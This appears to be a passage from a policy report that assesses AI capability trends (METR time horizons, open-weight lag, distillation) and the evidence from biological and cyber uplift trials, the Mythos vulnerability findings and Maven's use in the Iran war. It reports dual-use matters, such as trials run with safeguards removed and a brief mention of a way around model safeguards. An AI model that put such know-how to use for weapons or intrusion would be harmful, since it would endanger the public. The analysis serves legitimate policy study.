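METR has responded by writing longer tasks. But paying people to spend weeks on a task is expensive, so more of the task lengths are now expert guesses. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only five of the 31. Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the test's range. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older models.

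The doubling time of METR's time horizons is much more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

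In the formula, an error of 2.3 times in H shifts the date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. That is tolerable for a ten-year programme but serious for a 24-month one. The slope could also be biased. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their times would understate the length of those tasks, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

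In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of task length are equally hard for AI. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the older growth took less improvement than it seemed to. But the relationship between length and difficulty was nearly steady outside that range, and the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the objection explains little of their recent speed.

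### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. In most jobs, by contrast, an employee knows the history of a project, deals with other people and often has no agreed test of success. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or outside contractor. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

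The newest models have not closed this gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models tried to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

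Defenders of the trend can answer that capability can be lower today and still grow at the same rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from very different levels. If models are a fixed distance behind on messy work, that only delays the danger.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges this answer using data that OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks AI completes inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the trend implies horizons for the same models that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. If the gap were constant, a planner could add 20 months to the forecast. But Naam finds that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations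 did. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer than four months, and every date worked out from METR's chart is too early for such work by a growing margin.

Naam's evidence covers only a few months, and the slower growth comes from one company. His ratios also compare real work with horizons estimated from ECI scores, because METR's older tasks could not measure models this strong. The ratios are better evidence against extending METR's trend line far beyond its data than against the part METR measured.

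METR's and AISI's trends are a better guide to cyber operations than to most other military work. Hacking has an unusually clear outcome, since an intruder either gets into a system or does not, so a model can try again and learn from the result. This also makes it easy to train models to hack by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Success at planning a campaign or judging a rival's intentions cannot be checked as quickly. The difference fits the order in which proponents dropped premise 1.

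### Whether the trend will bend

The exponential trend in AI capability cannot last forever, because it depends on spending that cannot keep multiplying. Epoch notes that the 2024 speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If the speed-up was a one-off gain from moving compute into a neglected kind of training, growth might slow once that training takes up a large share of companies' budgets.

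The lack of a slowdown so far does not show whether a ceiling is near or very far away. METR fits an exponential to past time horizons because it describes them much better than a straight line. METR does not fit an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Until growth starts to slow, tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

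The trend could also bend upwards, as it did in 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic from 5 November. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz expects this to continue and notes that the assessment found no bottleneck that would prevent it. But Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment, and the confidence interval is wide enough that the speed-up could be modest.

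A small bend in the trend can change whether a defence that takes 24 months is ready before capability reaches the threshold. At a constant doubling time of four months, the same five doublings take 20 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the threshold arrives after 16 months. If each takes 25 percent longer, it arrives after 33 months, nine months after the defence is ready. A government cannot determine which case it is in from trend data gathered before the bend, but it can estimate how soon it will find out, since two or three doublings at the current pace take about a year.

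### From a score to a military effect

The trend charts do not show what a model with a 128-hour time horizon could do to an opponent, so its military capability has to be assessed separately. AISI acknowledges that its results do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how its skills would carry over to real systems with people defending them.

The link is weaker still outside cyber operations. Finding submarines depends on sensors and ocean conditions as well as software, and no one has measured a time horizon for it. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so even if each doubling took only four months, the last field would be affected more than three years after the first.

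Planners can still use the charts for timing if they get the threshold from another source, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do a dangerous task. A trend in general ability can then suggest how soon the next few models will need the same trial, without having to replace the trial's result.

### How far behind the followers are

The same scales can measure how long a lead lasts, most clearly by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or stop users from removing the safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones therefore limits how long only a few companies have a capability.

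*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the day an open-weight model's weights became public and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | United States | 71 |
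| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November 2026) | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (1 December 2026) | United States | 175 |

A follower falls another day behind each day until its next release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lead over Ergo was therefore also about three months. Mahmood's figure of three months, from May, still holds on this index.

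Other measures give a longer gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months on Epoch's index and calculates 4.4 months from METR's data. Mozilla campaigns for open software and would like the gap to be small, but the underlying data come from groups without that aim. The gap is wider in cyber capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch, October 2026), Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier.

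Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of tests cannot measure the gap fairly over several years. They claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only 130 days behind on Raschka's measure. But they consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If they are right, the practical gap has shrunk more since early 2025 than the test scores suggest.

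Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company holds a model back for four months and followers need three more months after its release to match it, the company's real lead is seven months. The published figures are therefore a minimum for the lead inside the laboratories, but closer to a maximum for the gap between America's public models and China's, since a Chinese company may also have a better unreleased model.

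### Distillation

Followers can catch up faster through distillation, which trains a "student" model to give the same replies as a stronger "teacher" model. The student's developer does not need the teacher's parameters and avoids much of the work of discovery. A leading company may have its model attempt a hard problem thousands of times to find an approach that works, but the student can start from the successful answer.

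The method works only if the student is already good enough to learn from the replies, and the replies convey only part of the teacher's capability. Companies can make copying harder by hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or limiting how much one customer may ask. None of these measures fully prevents it, because the copier can spread its questions over many accounts and looks much like an ordinary heavy user.

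The American agencies that warned of industrial-scale Chinese copying in September can see evidence that outsiders cannot, so their claim deserves some weight. But it is unclear how much copying explains why the gap is only three months, since a skilled team that read the published research and never used an American model might also be a few months behind. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so if it is the main reason followers stay close, they should take noticeably longer to match models that companies withhold than models they release.

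Chip controls don't stop questions and answers from crossing a border, and better algorithms erode the lead that the controls protect. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a country with a fixed stock of chips could, after two years, train a model that would have needed 36 times as many chips at the start. It would have to know the new algorithms, and the leader would have them too, with more chips to run them on. The controls can therefore keep a rival behind the leader without keeping it below a given level of dangerous capability for long.

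### What a lead of months is worth

A lead in months can be converted into a lead in capability. If followers trail by L months and the time horizon doubles every D months, the leader can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. A three-month lead with a four-month doubling time gives 1.7 times. For cyber tasks, a gap of six and a half months and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months give about 2.6 times. Such margins help a company compete for customers but fall far short of a monopoly. The leader has a kind of capability its rivals lack only when a threshold falls within the gap, and only until the followers cross it too.

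A policy of keeping a lead has to accomplish something before the lead ends. A six-month lead is long enough for software companies to use a withheld model to find and fix many flaws in their own software before attackers have an equivalent model. It is too short for a factory operator who needs two years to replace old control computers, and far too short for a navy to adapt. By the lead-time rule, work must begin on any defence that takes longer than the lead before the leader's own models have demonstrated the threat. Export controls and secrecy can lengthen the lead, but unless they extend it to years, most military programmes will still have to rely on forecasts.

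Adherents of the dominance doctrine can answer this difficulty, because they expect a small lead to grow once AI does most AI research. A measure like Raschka's would show this growth. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and begins to advance twice as fast as its nearest follower. A year later, the follower will have reached a level that the leader passed seven and a half months earlier, more than double the original lag.

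That has not happened among public models. METR's assessment dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, yet the best open-weight model was 95 days behind when Kimi K3 came out and 64 days behind when its successor did. The followers may have sped up as well, perhaps by copying or by using AI in their own research, or the acceleration may be too recent to have shown up. A company's unreleased models could also be pulling away from everyone else's, but this is harder to check from outside because Raschka's chart would not show it until the company released one.

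## Controlled tests: biological and cyber help from AI models

Uplift trials test whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon or a criminal enter a network. Researchers give two groups of people the same task. One group can use an AI model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Uplift is how much better the group with the model does. For hacking, researchers more often have the model attempt the task by itself.

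Such tests can also check a forecast from July 2023, when Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee how he expected AI models to help would-be attackers within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026.

### A forecast from July 2023

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described a six-month study in which Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts tested whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge, unavailable on Google or in textbooks, needed for a biological weapon. The models of the time could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years if developers did not add guardrails. That could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large-scale attack. He also thought people might misuse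 AI on a grand scale in cybersecurity, but offered no comparable study.

His extrapolation rested on three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of each chip was doubling every one to two years, and better algorithms were doubling what developers got out of the same hardware each year. Together, these multiply to about 6- to 20-fold growth a year. Over the forecast period, that compounds to between 32-fold (two years at the slow rate) and 8,000-fold (three years at the fast rate).

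These figures were a good reason to expect much better models, but they could not show how much better a model had to be before it supplied the missing pieces. The forecast also depends on that. Amodei's evidence on this point came from the biosecurity study, which he described publicly only in outline. He offered senators a private briefing on the rest.

### The trials of early 2024

RAND published one of the first controlled trials six months later. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 small teams of researchers play malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and write plans for a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four teams used only the internet, while the other eleven also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security then scored how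 workable each plan was.

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives a p-value of 0.64. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64 percent of the time.

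With only four teams in the control group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had access to a model. They also noted that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. Their result therefore supported Amodei's view of 2023 models but provided almost no evidence about his forecast.

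OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published at the end of January, was a larger study that tested individuals instead of teams. Half of its 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose some people in each group to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

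Critics said this conclusion could be too strong or too weak. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) argued that even "mild uplift" might overstate the result, because the study tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything with it. Walsh also reported complaints that OpenAI had applied a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. Such corrections help researchers avoid false alarms when they test many outcomes at once, but in a safety study they also make it easier to overlook a real danger. OpenAI itself warned against relying on significance alone.

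### The trial behind Anthropic's safeguards

By May 2025, the results looked different. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

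The control group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times the control group's, and the Sonnet 4 group's was 1.70 times. The ratio for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 on the same grading scheme. Every participant made critical errors, including those who used Claude.

Anthropic's threat analysis had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 came in under the lower threshold, but the margin was thin for a trial with so few people. If the control group had averaged 20 percent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would have been an uplift of 3.15 times. No model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial, because a perfect score is only four times a control group score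 of 25 percent.

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give serious help to people with basic technical training, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information, along with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but it wanted to build and test them before a model required them.

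Here, Anthropic applied the lead-time rule from the theory of preventive action to its own product. This was an easy case for the rule because the filters only used some computing power and occasionally blocked a legitimate question, and Anthropic could relax them if later tests were reassuring. A decision based on twenty or thirty people's written plans would be much harder to defend if it were burdensome or irreversible.

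### Novices in the laboratory

Making a working weapon takes much more than a written plan, so the next studies tested people in a laboratory, at first in very small trials. In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial of basic laboratory procedures with eight people. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. In a 2025 pilot with ten people, the group with AI did somewhat better, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

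The largest such trial ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received training only in safety and, before random assignment, in the general use of AI models.

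In the draw, 77 people got access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks: rate the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
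| Completing all three core tasks: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completing all three core tasks: actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells successfully (one of the three): actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks. The subject experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

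The other measurements showed more benefit from AI. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, although the difference just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent succeeded with AI and 62.5 percent without it, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them.

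An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they registered in advance.

### Why plans improve more than bench results

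The models in the Active Site trial did very well on written and computer-based biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices such problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

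The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the comparison with them less impressive. The study's design was also looser than Active Site's, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. But these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. Participants in both trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain why the gains were large on written questions but hard to detect in the lab.

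Part of the explanation is that better planning adds few successes when most novices fail to carry out the plan. Suppose a novice needs both a correct plan and correct execution to succeed. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 30 to 90 percent but the chance of carrying it out stays at 10 percent, overall success rises from 3 to 9 percent. In a trial the size of Active Site's, that would be about two successes against seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

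Carrying out the plan depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Text may be a poor way to teach it. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

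Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In the task of choosing the right pieces of DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group sent in its first orders sooner, but its orders were correct no more often than the other group's. An expert might have caught these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models.

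If these novices fail because of poor manual skill or observation, a more capable model will help them only a little, but it may correct the wrong answers that cause other failures. The Active Site trial contains evidence of both explanations. Growing cells was expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. The models' errors caused the trouble in the DNA task, which was one of the two that almost everyone failed. The null result is therefore less reassuring about later models than it first appears.

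### What a null result on an older model is worth

The Active Site trial could have missed a substantial benefit even from the models it tested. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

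The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. With the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the trial would produce a null result 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95 percent of the time if it had no effect. After seeing a null result, that person should still give the doubling a 40 percent chance. For a tripling, the same reasoning would lower the probability from 50 percent to about 22 percent.

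The trial's control group is its most useful part for assessing newer models. New AI releases don't affect how well novices do with only the internet, so 6.6 percent remains a fair baseline until the internet or the novices change. The uplift estimate, whose pooled range ended at 2.62, covers only the help that mid-2025 models gave untrained people, and a better model could exceed that range.

Trials of this kind will always lag behind the models. A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial notes in a METR post (2026) that companies released four new frontier models during it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Quicker tests could once rule out danger because models did worse than experts on them, but models now do better than experts on most of these tests.

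METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to calibrate the quick tests in between. This works only if the model stays on its developer's computers, where the developer can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. METR also advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

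Trials of 2026 models have so far been written exercises. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. People who had help from Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6. That is clear progress in a few months, but a plan with four critical errors still fails.

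The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, illustrates a change in what developers compare their models with. Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

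Comparing a new model with one that attackers can already download makes sense for judging a single release, but it can hide a large change over many releases. If each of ten models gives 1.2 times as much help as the one before, the last gives more than six times as much help as people had at the start, even though no single release looked alarming. Anthropic's 2025 trial avoided this problem by measuring success against the tools available in 2023.

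### How the biological forecast fared

Amodei was right that the models would become much better at supplying knowledge. In 2023 they could fill in some steps, but not reliably. By mid-2025, a novice with a model could outscore an expert on some written tests, and OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

The published trials don't support the stronger part of the forecast, that models would fill in all the missing pieces. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 trial all made critical errors, people using a 2026 model still made several, and novices with AI did no better at completing laboratory work than those without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

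Amodei predicted danger only if developers failed to add guardrails. Companies did add them, so the absence of an attack would prove little about his forecast either way. The trials still count against it, because Anthropic and Active Site both tested models with safeguards removed or filters turned off, and novices using those models still did not complete the whole task.

On this evidence, the forecast was right about the direction and probably too early. The evidence can't settle the timing, because the bench trial took place at the very start of the period Amodei named, and he forecast a substantial risk, which can be real even if the harm never happens. He could still turn out to be right about the models of 2026, since nobody has published a large laboratory trial of those.

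### From hacking puzzles to Claude Mythos

Cybersecurity took up much less of Amodei's testimony, but that part of his forecast has proved more accurate. In 2025, capture-the-flag contests were a common way to measure a model's hacking skill. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a computer system, and teams score points by finding it before time runs out. Unlike the biology trials, these contests compare a model directly with strong human teams.

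*GPT-5 at CTFs* reported that by November 2025, AI was competing with top international teams in capture-the-flag hacking contests, but AI could not yet run a whole operation alone. These contests leave out much of what a real intruder faces, because the designers guarantee a weakness to find, no defender is watching, and the exercise ends when the team has the flag. By 2026, Mythos Preview was also completing the longest hacking tasks that Britain's AI Security Institute had.

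These tests measure only the model, so they cannot show how much an unskilled person gains from using it. The institute therefore commissioned a trial like those in biology. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, focused on non-expert attackers, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. It ended about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so cyber trials with people have the same delay as the biological ones. The delay matters less in cyber, because users have fewer chances to make mistakes when a model can do most of the work itself.

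Mythos Preview was also used on real software, not just puzzles. Anthropic withheld it from the public in April 2026 and shared it with a limited group of companies, which used it to search for flaws. According to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*, they found thousands of critical bugs within weeks, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among those that confirmed the model's power. These bugs were in software people already relied on, and no one had planted them for a model to find.

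Anthropic's restricted release gave software makers time to fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable model, but it also left fewer outsiders able to check what Mythos could do. That makes confirmation from Mozilla and the British institute more useful than Anthropic's own account, because neither has an obvious interest in making the model look strong.

### Senator Warner's account

Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reproduces the passage from The Economist that reports Warner's remarks.

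Warner was well placed to hear about the test, and he named his source. But he was summarizing what his source told him, and neither man has described the test publicly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted later that month that no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's statement.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* describes the event as a controlled security evaluation in which the NSA was testing its own defences. TechRadar, drawing on the Associated Press, reports that American officials said Mythos had found flaws quickly but had not exploited them. By the officials' account, Warner's wording overstated what happened.

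Exploiting a flaw takes much more than finding it. Finding one shows that a system may be vulnerable, but an attacker must still reach the system, break in and evade any defenses inside. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so an outside attacker would have to get onto one before using any of its flaws. A tester working for the agency may start with access to the network.

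How much the test proved depends on what access the model had at the start, whether defenders were trying to stop it, how many systems it examined and what counted as success. Without those details, Warner's account adds little to the evidence that Mythos can defeat a defended network. Even the officials' milder version is serious, because if a model can find weaknesses within hours in systems that a leading intelligence agency built to resist foreign spies, owners of ordinary systems have reason to worry.

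Warner spoke one day before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two newer models. Tom's Hardware suggested that the test helped explain the order. The timing makes this plausible, but officials at the time cited a way around the models' safeguards.

### Where tests have replaced forecasts

In cyber operations, the concern no longer depends on what future models may do. Mythos has already had an effect, though on the defenders' side, by finding real flaws in software that people were using, which the companies responsible had to repair. The tests do not establish that AI can defeat an alert opponent; only a record of actual intrusions could. The Five Eyes agencies' warning of June 2026, which combined present danger with a forecast measured in months, fits this evidence fairly well.

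The biology tests have shown that AI models can help with knowledge and planning, but help with producing a weapon is still only predicted. A government that strengthens its biological defences because of AI is therefore acting mainly on the trend in capability, as it would have been in 2023, though it now has much better evidence that the predictions about knowledge and planning were sound.

The two fields also differ in how much a test can show. A hacking test takes place in software, as a real attack would. In a biology trial, researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make and release a dangerous virus, so they use harmless stand-ins, separate tasks and written plans. People who want to act early can fairly argue that only an outbreak would completely prove the biological danger, while sceptics can fairly reply that a danger no test could rule out would justify any precaution.

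Repeating the bench trial with current models would give both sides evidence to argue about, as well as principle. METR's post suggests that a gain of 15 percentage points would clarify what AI means for biosecurity. From Active Site's baseline, that would raise the share of novices finishing the core tasks from about 7 to 22 percent. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift would mean that about a third of novices finished the core tasks. In a trial of the same size, that would be roughly 25 people with AI help against five without, a gap that would almost certainly be large enough to detect even with Active Site's design.

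## Observed use: AI in war and in real intrusions

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned the strikes with software that used a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, for part of its work. No controlled test reproduces a war, in which the enemy hides and shoots back, the files may be years out of date, and staff have little time to check the software's output. Two computer intrusions, in 2025 and 2026, likewise involved AI hacking on real networks rather than in a laboratory.

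Real events are harder to interpret than tests. Nobody can refight a war without AI to compare the results, so the difference AI made is always partly a guess. The people who know most about it often have secrets to keep or products to sell. AI may also make an army work much faster without bringing it any closer to winning.

### From image recognition to Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, largely to have computers search drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. This kind of software, called computer vision, learns from labelled pictures to pick out vehicles, people and buildings, but it cannot read a report or write a plan.

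*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the use of the AI system Maven in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they had been driving home from work at an olive press, but the American military rejected his claim.

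Maven recognised objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since then.

The Maven Smart System that American forces used against Iran does much more. Palantir, an American software company, built it to combine satellite images, radar, reports from spies and other data in a single program. According to a Washington Post report, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets in Iran, gave their exact coordinates, ranked them by importance and helped assess each strike afterwards. A Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.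 By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

Much of the time that Maven saves comes from merging data in this way. A planner who once copied coordinates from one system to another can now do the whole job in one place, which would be useful even if the software contained no AI.

### What the language model added

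Published accounts of Claude's part in Maven differ widely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a modest role: quickly scanning and summarising relevant documents. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an Air Force officer writing in November calls Claude an "additional reasoning layer". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) says Claude and other tools generated targets, ranked them and matched them to weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

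The model has a much larger role in the last account than in the first, because proposing to bomb a naval base gives it a part in the decision, while summarising ten reports about the base saves an analyst some reading. The accounts identify the model only as Claude, without a version, and no one has published records of its prompts or answers.

The modest account fits better with how the first day's targets were chosen. American planners had been preparing for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" building target lists. Software may have sorted and ranked those lists very quickly, but it did not need to find a thousand new targets. Albergotti reports that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that people select fixed ones in advance. However, two people familiar with the system told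 the Post that pairing Claude with Maven had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. That would be a large contribution for a tool that only summarised documents.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic offers a little more evidence about how much the military depends on language models. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected to finish replacing Claude in classified work about seven months after the war began. So the military did not think it depended on any one company's model. But it was replacing Claude with other frontier models, some tuned for military use, so the switch does not show that it could have managed without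 a language model.

### A thousand targets a day

The American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The clearest benefit was to aircrews. According to the Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. His command uses the tool, so he is well informed but hardly neutral, and he did not attribute the gain to a frontier model.

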